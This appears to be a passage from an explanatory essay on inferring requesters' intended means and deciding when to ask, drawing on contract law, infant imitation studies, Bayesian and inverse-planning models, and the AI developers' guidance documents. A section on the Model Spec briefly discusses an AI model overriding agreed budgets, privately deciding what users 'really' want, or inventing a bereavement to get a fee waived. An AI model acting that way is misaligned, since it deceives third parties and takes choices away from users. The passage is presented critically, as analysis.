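Each rule so far is meant to match what the requester most likely wants. Contract law has a similar kind of rule, the *majority default*, which gives the parties the term that most people in their position would have chosen. "Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts" (1989), by the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, argues that lawmakers should sometimes use a *penalty default* instead. This gives at least one party a term it would not want, so that it has a reason to state its wishes in advance.

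One of their examples is how US law treats missing terms in a sale of goods. A court can supply a reasonable price if the contract omits one, but it will generally refuse to enforce a contract that omits the quantity, which amounts to a default quantity of zero. Hardly any buyer and seller would want zero, so the rule gives them a reason to name a quantity, which they can do far more easily than a court can reconstruct one afterwards.

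Another example is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case of 1854. A mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft to the engineers, who needed it as a pattern for a new one. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits, which he had no reason to foresee. Ayres and Gertner see the rule as an incentive to share information. A miller who stands to lose an unusual amount has to tell the carrier, who can then take more care or charge more. If carriers were liable for every loss, that miller could keep quiet and get extra protection at the ordinary price.

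An office could adopt a penalty default for coffee by having helpers bring nothing until the requester names a source. To compare this with the ordinary habit, we can use invented numbers. Suppose that 80 of 100 requests are for the machine and 20 are for the café, and that naming the source costs the requester €0.05 in effort. Under the ordinary habit, half of the café drinkers forget to mention the café. Under the penalty default, ten of the 100 requesters haven't heard of the rule.

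| Rule for a bare "Get me a coffee" | Cost of the extra words | Mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority default: use the machine | 10 × €0.05 = €0.50 | 10 people get the wrong coffee |
| Penalty default: bring nothing | 90 × €0.05 = €4.50 | 10 people get no coffee |

The penalty default costs €4.00 more in words, or €0.40 for each of the ten mistakes, so it is worth having only if the wrong coffee is at least €0.40 worse than no coffee. Most people would rather have the wrong coffee than none, so the majority default is clearly better. The answer changes when a wrong action does more harm than inaction, such as "Book me a flight to Chicago" when the ticket is non-refundable and the requester hasn't given a date.

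Penalty defaults also depend on the requester knowing about them. Companies with lawyers can learn the rule about quantities, but someone who asks a new colleague for a coffee doesn't know how that colleague handles incomplete requests. If the colleague comes back with nothing, the requester will think them unhelpful rather than realize that the request should have been clearer. Also, a court sees the gap after the deal has gone wrong, when it is too late for the parties to settle the point calmly, whereas a helper can usually ask for the missing information beforehand, without punishing anyone for leaving it out.

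Majority defaults therefore suit most everyday requests. A penalty default makes sense in a standing arrangement that both sides know about, for the few details that only the requester can supply and that are expensive to get wrong. For example, the office can announce once that it makes no purchases without a spending limit. A requester who forgets the limit then loses a few minutes rather than a few hundred euros.

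## Telling whether an unusual means was intended

Suppose a colleague shows a new employee how the coffee machine works and presses the button with an elbow. If the colleague has a full cup in each hand, the new employee will use a finger later. If the colleague's hands are empty, the elbow is puzzling, and the new employee may use an elbow too in case the button is sticky or gives a small shock.

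The same reasoning applies when a request names an unusual means. If the coffee machine is working, "Get me a coffee from the café" suggests the requester cares about the café, since a shorter request would also have produced a coffee. If the machine is broken, the café may just be the nearest place that still has coffee, and the requester might be equally happy with the machine once it works again. As with Pollack's mistaken plans, the inference depends on whether the requester believes the machine is broken. Horn and Levinson argued that unusual wording can also point to an unusual means, but this inference depends on the circumstances.

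### The principle of rational action

The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra proposed that even infants interpret actions in this way. Under their *principle of rational action*, observers assume that an agent pursues its goal by the most efficient action available. An observer who knows any two of the action, the goal and the constraints on the agent can therefore infer the third.

Researchers first tested the idea with simple animations. Infants of 12 months watched a small circle repeatedly jump over a rectangle to reach a larger circle, until they lost interest. The rectangle then disappeared. Infants looked longer if the circle kept jumping than if it took the straight path, although the straight path was new to them. Since infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect, they seem to have expected the circle to take the shorter route. In a later version, a screen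 hid the space beneath the jump. Infants of the same age looked longer when removing the screen revealed no obstacle, which suggests they had assumed that something made the jump necessary.

Wik (2021), in *Teleological Stance*, combined 15 papers on such expectations, covering 1,020 infants aged 3 to 15 months. On average, infants looked 0.43 standard deviations longer at the inefficient action, a fairly small effect. They showed no clear preference in control conditions, such as those where the agent had been inefficient from the start. Wik also found signs that positive results were more likely to be published, so the true effect may be smaller.

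The version with the screen is like the situation of a helper who hears "from the café" and hasn't seen the machine that day. The helper can infer some reason for going to the café. But the machine may be broken, or the requester may dislike its coffee, and the café itself matters only in the second case. Checking the machine would help to show which reason applies.

### The head-touch experiment

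The best-known test of whether infants also act on this inference began as a study of memory. In *Infant Imitation After a 1-Week Delay*, Meltzoff (1988) showed 14-month-olds an adult who leaned forward and lit up a box by touching it with the forehead. A week later, 8 of 12 infants did the same, while no infant who hadn't seen the demonstration used their head. The infants' imitation was odd because pressing the box by hand is easier.

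Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001), in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, suspected that the infants had noticed the adult's free hands and concluded that there must be a good reason for using the head. They tested this by changing what the adult's hands were doing:

1. Each infant sat on their mother's lap, out of reach of a touch-sensitive lamp on a box.
2. The adult said she was cold and asked for a blanket. For 13 infants she draped it over her shoulders and left her hands free. For the other 14 she held it closed with both hands.
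3. She lit the lamp with her forehead three times.
4. A week later, the infants could play with the lamp for themselves. They counted as copying her if they touched it with their head, or leaned to within 10 cm of it, in the first 20 seconds.

When the adult's hands were free, 69% of the infants copied the head touch, compared with 21% when she was holding the blanket. The three psychologists published these figures in *Nature* in 2002. Their 2001 report gives 75% and 27%, but its count of 12 imitators among 27 infants fits the 2002 percentages.

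On their account, infants judge efficiency twice, once for the adult and once for themselves. An adult holding a blanket has to use her head, but the infant doesn't, so the infant uses a hand. An adult with free hands could have pressed the lamp with them, so her choice to use her head suggests that doing so has some advantage.

But the infants who copied her also used the easier method. Every infant in both groups pressed the lamp by hand at least once, and 9 of the 12 imitators did so before using their head, so they had already reached the goal when they added the unusual means. Gergely and colleagues suggested that these infants were trying to find out what the head was good for, or perhaps reminding the adult of a funny game.

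Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, found a similar pattern with a different task. An adult made a toy dog walk up to a house and jump in through the chimney. During this demonstration, the door was locked for half of the 32 infants and open for the other half. It was always open when the infants took their turn. Of the 16 infants who had seen the dog ignore an open door, 13 used the chimney, compared with 7 of the 16 who had seen it face a locked one. The difference came mainly from the second of two trials and was not significant in the first. Infants who used both entrances in one trial always tried the door first.

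### Distraction

In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) pointed out that the two blanket conditions also look different. An adult wrapped up to the neck looks strange, and infants who stare at the blanket may notice less of what she does with her head. They repeated the original conditions and added two in which the explanations predict different results. In one, the adult wrapped herself in the blanket before a five-minute warm-up game and played without using her hands, so the infants had time to get used to her appearance. In the other, her hands were free, but she put two boxes with red smiley faces on the table.

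| Condition | Copying if infants judge efficiency | Copying if infants get distracted | Infants who copied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hands free | High | High | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Hands holding the blanket | Low | Low | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Hands holding the blanket, familiar sight | Low | High | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Hands free, smiley faces on the table | High | Lower | 8 of 15 (53%) |

The third row is the strongest evidence for distraction. The adult's hands were as busy as in the second row, and for longer, yet most infants copied her. The fourth row is weaker evidence, because 53% doesn't differ significantly from either 71% or 29%. Beisert and colleagues found a significant trend only when they ranked three of the conditions from least to most distracting.

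The experiment's results don't rule out rational thinking as the explanation, although in the Max Planck Society's press release, *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* (2012), the head of the research group said they did. An adult who spends five minutes kicking a ball while clutching a blanket could easily put the blanket down, so infants may have come to see "no hands" as her choice or as the rule of a game. Distraction also doesn't easily explain why, in the original experiment, 6 of the 11 infants who didn't copy the blanket-holding adult pointed at her a week later, often smiling or giggling. Gergely and colleagues took this to mean that the infants remembered the head touch and chose not to copy it, though the infants may only have recognised her.

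### Posture

In 2011 the psychologist Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed another explanation, *motor resonance*. On this view, seeing an action activates the observer's own motor programme for it, more strongly when the two bodies are in similar positions. Infants put their hands on the table for support when they lean forward to touch the lamp. The adult with free hands also had hers on the table, unlike the adult holding the blanket.

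Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, summarise how Paulus and colleagues tested this by separately varying whether the adult's hands were free and whether they were on the table. In one condition, she held her free hands in the air. In another, she rested each hand on a ball, so that her hands were on the table but busy. Infants copied her most often when her hands were on the table, whether or not they were free. In a further experiment, Paulus and colleagues mounted the lamp so that infants could reach it with their heads without supporting themselves, and the differences between conditions disappeared.

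Beisert and colleagues object that posture can't explain their familiar-blanket condition, where the adult's hands were off the table and 73% of infants still copied her. They think the raised hands were another distraction, whereas infants had got used to the balls because the adult played with them first. In *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) criticise a different condition, in which a large button held the blanket closed and left the adult's hands free underneath. Infants rarely copied her, which supports the posture account only if the infants understood that her hands were free. They couldn't see her hands, and they may not have known what buttons do.

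Paulus (2012), in *Is It Rational to Assume that Infants Imitate Rationally?*, also doubts that infants could make the original inference, because they would have to know what other people can do, reason about their own and others' bodies, and consider what somebody could have done instead. Even children of two and a half have trouble choosing which of two adults could help them, such as a tall or a short person when an object is in a high cupboard. Choosing a helper may be harder than expecting an efficient action, though. Langeloh, Buttelmann and colleagues, in *12- to 14-month-olds expect unconstrained agents to act efficiently*, recorded brain activity in three experiments and concluded that infants do expect efficient action in the head-touch task. But such an expectation may involve very little reasoning. Schwier and colleagues acknowledge that an infant can look longer at a detour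 simply because people don't usually take one.

### Communication

Gergely and Csibra came to think that efficiency explained only half of the result. In *Beyond rational imitation* (2013), Király, Csibra and Gergely conceded that the first account was almost impossible to prove wrong, because it could explain either outcome. Infants who didn't copy the head touch could be said to have judged it inefficient for themselves, and those who did copy it could be said to have assumed it was efficient for some unknown reason.

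In their new explanation, it matters that the adult addresses the infant:

1. The adult makes eye contact and calls the infant by name, so the infant expects to learn something useful.
2. The infant learns that the lamp lights up and that touching it makes this happen.
3. If the adult's hands are busy, using her head is the most efficient way to touch the lamp. There is nothing more to explain, and the infant later uses a hand.
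4. If her hands are free, efficiency doesn't explain the head. The infant concludes that touching the lamp *with the head* is part of what the adult is teaching.

On this account, infants should copy the odd means only when the adult is communicating with them. Király and colleagues tested 69 infants aged 14 months. About half saw the adult demonstrate the head touch in the usual way. The others watched from a play area two metres away as an adult did the same thing without ever looking at them or speaking to them.

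| | Hands free | Hands holding the blanket |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adult addresses the infant | 11 of 17 (65%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Adult ignores the infant | 5 of 17 (29%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |

The original difference appeared only when the adult addressed the infant. Neither distraction nor posture readily explains why it vanished in the second row, because the blanket and the adult's posture were the same in both rows and infants watched her for similar amounts of time. However, the rows also differed in distance and in whether the adult was present when the infant tried the lamp.

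A second experiment tested whether the adult's presence mattered. She always addressed the infants and kept her hands free. A week later, 9 of 13 infants copied the head touch with her in the room and 9 of 18 without her, not a significant difference. When she stopped just short of the lamp and it stayed dark, only 1 of 14 copied her. Addressing the infants was therefore not enough to make them copy the odd action, which also had to achieve something.

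This account does not explain Beisert and colleagues' familiar-blanket result, because the adult in that experiment addressed the infants but had her hands full. None of the explanations fits every experiment, and more than one may be partly right.

### How well the result replicates

In *Why do infants imitate selectively?*, Langeloh (2019) calls the pattern "selective imitation", a term that doesn't assume infants reason about it. Her review lists several successful replications. One of them, Zmyj and colleagues (2009), added a condition in which the adult's hands were fastened to the table. Twelve-month-olds copied the head touch significantly less often when the adult's hands were fastened than when they were free, but not when the adult was holding a blanket.

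Heimann and colleagues tested 30 children in a laboratory and 33 at home or in day care. The same share, 46%, copied the head touch whether the adult's hands were visible or covered.

| Study | Age | Copied when the usual means was open | Copied when it was blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gergely and colleagues | 14 months | 69% | 21% |
| Schwier and colleagues | 12 months | 81% | 44% |
| Zmyj and colleagues | 12 months | 75% | 50% (blanket), 25% (fastened hands) |
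| Beisert and colleagues, original conditions | 14 months | 71% | 29% |
| Király and colleagues, adult addresses infant | 14 months | 65% | 24% |
| Heimann and colleagues | 13 and 17 months on average | 46% | 46% |

One possible reason is that the adult in Heimann and colleagues' experiments never shivered or said she was cold, so the children had less reason to think she needed to hold the blanket. But the distraction and posture accounts also predict less copying when a blanket covers the adult's hands and body, so the result is hard to reconcile with them too.

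The groups were small in every study. A rough calculation from the original experiment puts the true difference between 15 and 80 percentage points. The same calculation for Heimann and colleagues allows a difference of up to about 25 points in either direction. A modest effect would fit both results. Beisert and colleagues, who reject the original explanation, reproduced the original difference almost exactly, which is encouraging.

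### From copying to carrying out a request

The infants were free to play and nobody asked them to light the lamp, so their actions show what they found worth doing, which could differ from what they thought the adult wanted. The experiments also can't show whether the inference is correct, because the adult was following a script and used her head on purpose in every condition. Finding out whether people who name an unusual means usually care about it would require asking them.

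The experiments are more useful for showing what the inference depends on. If Király and colleagues are right, an odd means carries more weight when somebody deliberately communicates it. A request is always addressed to someone, so the words "from the café" should count for more than having once seen the requester walk there. The infants also copied the odd means only loosely. Of the 28 who used their heads in Király and colleagues' first experiment, only three began with the forehead, and ten used their mouths. They kept the feature that made the action unusual and let the details vary. A helper could reasonably do the same by going to the café but queuing at any till.

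The inference also affects how a helper should read a requester's past behaviour. Suppose she bought her coffee at the café every day last month, while she was on crutches and the machine was up a flight of stairs. Her habit would normally outweigh the office's, as a course of dealing outweighs a usage of trade. But the stairs explain her habit and are no obstacle to the helper, so the habit is weak evidence about whether she would accept coffee from the machine. It would be much stronger evidence if she had walked past a working machine every day.

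Király and colleagues' criticism of the first account also applies here. A helper who assumes there is always a good reason for an unusual means can explain any choice after the fact. The requester may have named the café out of habit, or because she is new and hasn't noticed the machine. Before concluding that she wants café coffee in particular, the helper should check that she knew about the machine and thought it was working.

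## Weighing the evidence and deciding whether to ask

Evidence about a request can conflict. In the office, "Get me a coffee" normally means coffee from the machine. But if the requester hands over a banknote as she says it, and the machine only takes coins, the banknote is evidence that she means the café. The helper can use probability theory to weigh this evidence against the office's habit and to work out how much doubt remains, which the helper needs to know before deciding whether to ask.

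### Bayes' rule for intended means

Let m be a means that the requester may intend, u the wording of her request, and e the circumstances. Bayes' rule is then:

P(m | u, e) ∝ P(m) × P(u, e | m)

The *prior*, P(m), is how likely the requester was to intend m before the helper considered the wording and circumstances. The *likelihood*, P(u, e | m), is how probable that wording and those circumstances would be if the requester intended m. The helper multiplies the two for each means and scales the results to add up to 1. This gives the *posterior*, the probability of each means given the evidence.

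The numbers below are invented, but a helper could estimate such priors from earlier requests. All three means fit the words "Get me a coffee" equally well, so the likelihoods depend only on the banknote.

| Means | Prior | Likelihood of the banknote | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office machine | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.0144 | 0.06 |
| Café | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.2340 | **0.94** |
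| Colleague's cup | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | Less than 0.01 |

The probability of the café rises from 0.26 to 0.94 because a requester who means the café is 45 times as likely to hand over a banknote as one who means the machine. Odds of nearly 3 to 1 in favour of the machine become odds of 16 to 1 in favour of the café. The banknote is equally unlikely for the machine and the cup, so the machine remains 36 times as likely as the cup.

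Wording counts in the same way. Suppose the requester asks for "a proper coffee", and people who mean the café are three times as likely to say this as people who mean the machine. This triples the odds in favour of the café, to about 49 to 1. But the helper can only multiply the odds this way if the two pieces of evidence are independent given the means. If the requester says "Here's some money" as she holds out the note, the words add almost nothing, and counting them separately would make the helper overconfident.

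The prior prevents the mistake in Carberry's post office example. Very few people who walk into a post office have come to register for the draft, so the posterior is low even though the likelihood is high.

### Inverse planning

The likelihoods in the table were guesses, but *inverse planning* is a way to calculate them. It works backwards from someone's actions to the goal that would make those actions rational, whereas a planner starts with a goal and works out which actions would reach it efficiently. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) bases its version partly on Gergely and Csibra's principle of rational action.

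People don't always choose the most efficient action, so the usual formula allows for some error. The probability that someone takes action a is proportional to exp(−β × Q(a)), where Q(a) is the total effort needed to reach the goal if they begin with a. The larger β is, the more reliably they choose the most efficient action.

For example, suppose the requester asks for a coffee, then takes her own mug out of the cupboard and puts it beside the machine. If she means the machine, fetching the mug lowers the total cost from 4 to 3, because the helper won't have to look for one. If she means the café, which has its own cups, fetching the mug raises the total from 4 to 6. With β at 1, she would fetch it 73% of the time if she meant the machine and 12% of the time if she meant the café. Seeing her fetch it therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the machine by about six. With β at 2, meaning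 she wastes effort less often, the percentages are 88% and 2%, so the same action is much stronger evidence and multiplies the odds by about 49.

### Adding language

Ying and colleagues combined this kind of reasoning with spoken instructions. They showed 120 people animations of a human and a robot working together in a maze to reach one of four coloured gems. Half of the participants also saw an instruction the human had given the robot, such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" Both the model and the participants were only watching, and their guesses about the goal correlated at 0.96. The guesses settled on a goal sooner with instructions.

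A year later the same group built an assistant that had to act on its guesses. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, called the method *cooperative language-guided inverse plan search*, or CLIPS. It works as follows:

1. The assistant lists the goals that the human might have and treats them as equally likely.
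2. For each goal, a planning program works out how the human would expect the two of them to divide up the work.
3. The assistant calculates how likely the human would be to say what they said under each plan. It assumes that people mention only a few important steps, such as passing a key, because long instructions take effort. A language model then estimates how likely the sentence is as a way of expressing those steps.
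4. The assistant multiplies the probability of each goal by the likelihood of the sentence and of the human's own actions.
5. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals according to their probabilities.

In the fourth step, the assistant leaves out its own actions. Otherwise, an assistant that hadn't moved yet might treat its own inaction as part of the human's plan and conclude that the human had a goal that needed no help.

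The method can infer details that the request doesn't specify. In one problem, the human asks for "a red key" when there are three, and the assistant picks the one that fits where the human seems to be going. In another, the human asks for one red key but needs two to reach the gem, so the assistant fetches both. In a simulated household, the human puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant should bring three of each.

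Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 maze problems and 25 household problems. They compared it with versions that used only the words or only the actions, and with assistants that carried out the instruction literally. On the maze problems, they also tested 100 people, who each answered 15 problems, and GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images.

| | Maze: probability given to the true goal | Maze: share of chosen help that was right | Household: probability given to the true goal | Household: share of chosen help that was right |
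| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 0.63 | 87% |
| Words only | 0.55 | 90% | 0.37 | 59% |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 43% | 0.25 | 61% |
| Literal assistant (the better version for the maze) | – | 65% | – | 64% |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 39% | – | – |
| People | 0.67 | 83% | – | – |

The maze had four gems, so guessing at random would give the true goal a probability of 0.25. GPT-4V and the version that used only actions did little better. CLIPS's answers correlated more closely with the average human answer than the median participant's did (0.93 versus 0.85 for goals, and 0.96 versus 0.87 for how to help).

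These results come from favourable conditions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote the problems themselves, and the simulated human who completed each task followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes people make. The method also has to consider every possible goal, which becomes impractical when there are many. GPT-4V saw only the last frame of each animation, and its score is weak evidence of how the much stronger models of 2026 would perform.

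CLIPS also couldn't ask questions. It chose actions by their expected cost under its current beliefs, without considering whether an action would reveal more about the goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed adding clarifying questions later. The developers of the most widely used AI assistants instead describe in prose how a model should interpret requests, and train it to follow the description.

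### When the goal is known and the means isn't

CLIPS infers what the human wants to achieve. In the coffee example, the helper already knows the goal but not which way of getting coffee the requester has in mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the assistant could also be modeled as uncertain about how much the human minds each action, which is more useful for the office. One hypothesis might be that the requester doesn't mind machine coffee, and another that she dislikes it as much as losing €8.00. When her dislike is added to the prices used earlier, the machine has the lowest total under the first hypothesis and the café under the second.

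The costs must also include harm to other people, or the assistant would take the colleague's cup. In the maze, picking up any suitable key harms no one, so an assistant can do well there without learning which methods people object to.

A further difficulty is that CLIPS plans from the actual state of the world and assumes that the human does too. If the coffee machine is broken, no sensible plan includes it, so the assistant would conclude that the requester means the café. To allow for mistaken plans of the kind Pollack described, the assistant would have to calculate one set of likelihoods for a requester who knows about the fault and another for one who doesn't, and weight each set by the probability of that case.

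### When to ask

Even a probability of 0.94 leaves a 6% chance that the helper will choose the wrong means. Suppose the helper's best guess has a probability p of being wrong, an error would cost L, and asking would cost c, including the interruption and the delay. Acting on the guess has an expected cost of p × L. Asking costs c, if the answer settles the matter. The helper should therefore ask when:

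p × L > c

Suppose asking carries a loss of 1 and bringing the wrong coffee a loss of 10. Going to the café without asking then has an expected loss of 0.06 × 10 = 0.6, so the helper should go. If the coffee is for an important client and an error carries a loss of 50, the expected loss is 3 and the helper should ask. The two options are equal when an error carries a loss of about 17.

If an answer would still leave a chance of error r, the benefit of asking is only (p − r) × L. For example, the reply "whatever's easiest" may lower the chance of error from 6% to 5%. Even if the loss from an error, L, is 50, the benefit is only 0.5, so the question isn't worth asking.

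Some errors can also do more harm than others. Suppose the requester waves vaguely towards a desk, and the helper thinks there is a 0.60 probability that she means the colleague's cup and a 0.40 probability that she means the machine. Wrongly taking the cup would do 20 units of harm, and wrongly using the machine would do 2. The expected harm is 0.40 × 20 = 8 for taking the cup and 0.60 × 2 = 1.2 for using the machine. If the helper can't ask, the machine is the better choice even though she is less likely to have meant it. If the requester can be asked and says she meant the cup, the helper may still need to ask the colleague, because only the colleague can give it away.

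Sometimes one action suits several interpretations. In one of the maze problems, the human asks the assistant to unlock a red door when there are two. CLIPS chooses the door that leads to both of the likely gems, which avoids much of the harm of guessing wrong.

A helper can also announce the plan and start on it. Saying "I'll go to the café, then" lets the requester object without requiring her to answer. Suppose this carries a penalty of 0.1 and prevents 80% of errors.

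| Cost of an error | Act silently | Announce and act | Ask and wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.60 | **0.22** | 1.00 |
| 50 | 3.00 | **0.70** | 1.00 |
| 100 | 6.00 | 1.30 | **1.00** |

With these numbers, announcing the plan is best until the loss from an error reaches 75. Announcing works less well if the requester isn't listening, or if the helper finishes before she can object, as software often does.

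### When the probabilities are wrong

The calculation depends heavily on small numbers that are hard to estimate. In the banknote example, the likelihood of 0.02 for the machine means that only one in fifty people who want machine coffee would hand over a note. If the true figure is one in ten, perhaps because people often send the helper to get change, the probability of the café falls from 0.94 to 0.76. The chance of error is then 0.24, and with an error cost of 10 the helper should ask. Without the option of announcing the plan, the decision changes at a likelihood of just under 0.04, and few people could tell from experience whether the right figure was 0.02 or 0.04.

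As a precaution, the helper can repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest values that seem reasonable. If the answer is the same each time, the helper doesn't need a better estimate. If it changes, asking is usually safer when an error could do far more harm than a question.

The helper can also go wrong by leaving a means off the list, such as buying the coffee from the kiosk in the lobby, which also takes notes. An omitted means has a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. Suppose the helper reserves 0.02 of the prior for "something else", taken from the machine's share, and gives the banknote a likelihood of 0.5 in that case. The chance that the café is wrong rises from about 0.06 to about 0.094. If an error carries a loss of 10, the expected loss from acting is then 0.94, just below the loss from asking.

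Software has the same problem when it gets its probabilities from a language model, because a model that writes well can still be too confident about which sentence a person would say. Ying and colleagues used an older, smaller version of GPT-3 because its probabilities for sentences seemed reasonably accurate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also chose older models, which spread their probabilities more widely. The remedy is to compare the stated probabilities with results. If a helper's 94% estimates are right only 80% of the time, the helper should use 0.20 as the chance of error.

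### Actions that can't be undone

If the helper can undo a mistake, the only harm is the trouble of undoing it. A requester who wanted coffee from the machine but gets one from the café loses a few euros and some time, and can still get one from the machine. A non-refundable ticket to the wrong city costs much more, and the helper can't recover the money by learning of the mistake afterwards.

It makes sense for a helper to do the reversible steps before asking. Someone booking a flight for a requester can compare prices and fill in the form, then confirm the date with them just before paying. By then the helper knows more and may have only one question left. Asking at the start would interrupt the requester just as much, and new doubts might still come up later.

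For very serious errors, the rule requires more precision than a helper can have. If an error is 10,000 times as bad as asking, the helper should act only if the chance of error is below 0.0001. Hardly anyone can tell 99.99% certainty from 99.9%, yet at 99.9% acting would be, on average, ten times as bad as asking. A fixed rule, such as always confirming before deleting somebody's files, is more dependable here than a fresh calculation.

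Confirming everything has a drawback too. OpenAI (2025) pointed out in its guidance for models that people who have to approve many trivial actions may get used to approving every request automatically. Each question then still takes time but gives little protection, even when it is important.

### What AI developers tell their models

That guidance comes from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The 2025 edition told models to avoid unnecessary questions and to assume that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being", which amounts to a prior for requests from strangers. If the intent was still unclear, the model was to give an answer that would work on several interpretations, or make a safe guess, while stating its assumptions and asking questions where appropriate. A model acting on a user's behalf was to minimise the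 "expected irreversible costs" of a misunderstanding. This is close to the rule for asking, but it gives most weight to errors that nobody can undo.

OpenAI published the current edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says one reason for the update is that models now take more consequential actions and need to understand people's intentions in situations their instructions don't address. A new subsection covers how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform a model's view of what someone wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

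The first example below comes from Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) and the next three from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. Both articles report on the current edition. The last example is from the 2025 edition. The third column shows the result of applying the rule for asking.

| Request | What the model should do | Explanation under the rule |
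| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare job offers for a user who has mentioned wanting predictable hours | Use that preference, but show the assumption so that the user can correct it | Stating an assumption is cheap and catches many errors |
| Order a chocolate fondant for a user who wanted help resisting impulse sweets | Ask once, then order if the user confirms | Two of the user's wishes conflict, so the chance of error is high |
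| Order cupcakes for the class of the same user's child | Order without asking | The earlier wish probably doesn't apply, so the chance of error is low |
| Book a business trip to London | First propose limits, including a $4,000 budget and 24 hours to finish | Errors are expensive, and one answer settles many later choices |
| Delete old promotional emails | Offer to archive them instead | The user can recover an archived email, so an error costs less |

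In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new edition similar to the old one but criticises its new examples. Several considerations already settle their answers, he argues, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The cupcake example is easy because the user says who the cupcakes are for. Deciding whether to ask would be harder if the same user ordered a dozen cupcakes without explanation.

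The Spec also departs from the rule for asking by forbidding the model to exceed limits it has agreed on with the user, even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest. Under the rule alone, a model that was almost certain the user would approve could spend $4,050 on the London trip without asking. The Spec treats the budget as a constraint rather than as one more factor to weigh. This is less convenient, but the user doesn't have to rely on the model's estimate of what she would approve.

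In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also distinguishes a prediction from a decision, warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as the user's decision not to send it. Under the rule for asking, a 99% chance that the requester would agree is nearly as good as her agreement. That is reasonable for choosing between two coffee machines, but less so when she would want to make the choice herself.

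Permission to act without asking also has limits. Clubic describes a model that is allowed to pay a supplier's regular bills of up to $5,000 without checking, but might still have to stop because of the bank details on one of them. In another example, the user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, but customer service makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model isn't allowed to invent a death in the family, so it has to report that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

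Mowshowitz regrets that the current edition lets a user explicitly override the principle of controlling side effects, which no user could previously override. He also reports the view of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that this makes no practical difference because users could already authorise side effects.

Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution for Claude, first published in 2023 and replaced with a new text in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action, and thinks the October update widened the difference. When a user's preferences are unstated, an emphasis on character leaves more to the model's judgement of what a considerate assistant would do. This may help when a request resembles none of the written examples, while explicit rules make it easier for a user to predict when the model will stop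 and ask. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, however, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully follow the updated Spec.

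## Learning the rules from observed requests

So far, the default rules and prior probabilities have come from somebody who already knows the office. A new employee has to pick them up by watching, and a program could try to learn them from a log of past requests. Each entry would record the words of the request, the circumstances, what the helper did, and whether the requester accepted it. The learner has to infer the default rules and their exceptions from these entries, then apply them to new requests.

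### Forty coffee requests

Here is an invented log of 40 requests for coffee. For now, assume that every requester accepted what the helper brought.

| | Machine | Café | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No guests present | 28 | 2 | 30 |
| Guests present | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 29 | 11 | 40 |

The rule "always use the machine" matches 29 of the 40 entries. Adding "except when guests are present" raises this to 37, because the rule then matches nine café trips it had missed and misses one machine coffee it had matched. If guests made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in only about two logs in a million. It is less certain how often guests lead to a café trip, since nine trips out of ten would be unsurprising if the true rate were anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%.

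A learner could also fit the last three entries by adding "except on 4 March" and two similar rules, but a helper would learn nothing from these about the next request. The learner therefore needs some way to distinguish exceptions, which follow a pattern, from accidents.

### A default first, then its exceptions

Shakerin, Salazar and Gupta (2017), in *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories*, make this distinction the basis of a program called FOLD, a forerunner of the FOLD-R++ program mentioned earlier. FOLD starts with some background facts, a set of positive examples that the rules should cover, and a set of negative examples that they shouldn't. It then works as follows:

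1. Start with a rule that covers everything.
2. Add the condition that best separates the positive examples from the negative ones. At this stage, a condition can only say that something is present, so "guests" is allowed but "no guests" isn't.
3. When no further condition helps, take the negative examples that the rule still covers, swap the roles of positive and negative, and run the same procedure on them. Any rule that this produces is an exception to the first one.
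4. If the leftover examples have no pattern, list them individually as noise.
5. Repeat until the rules cover every positive example.

To compare conditions in the second step, FOLD calculates each one's *information gain*:

gain = t × [log₂(p₁ / (p₁ + n₁)) − log₂(p₀ / (p₀ + n₀))]

Here p₀ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative examples that the rule covers before adding the condition, p₁ and n₁ are the numbers afterwards, and t is the number of positive examples that the rule still covers. A condition scores well if it makes the rule more accurate without losing many positive examples.

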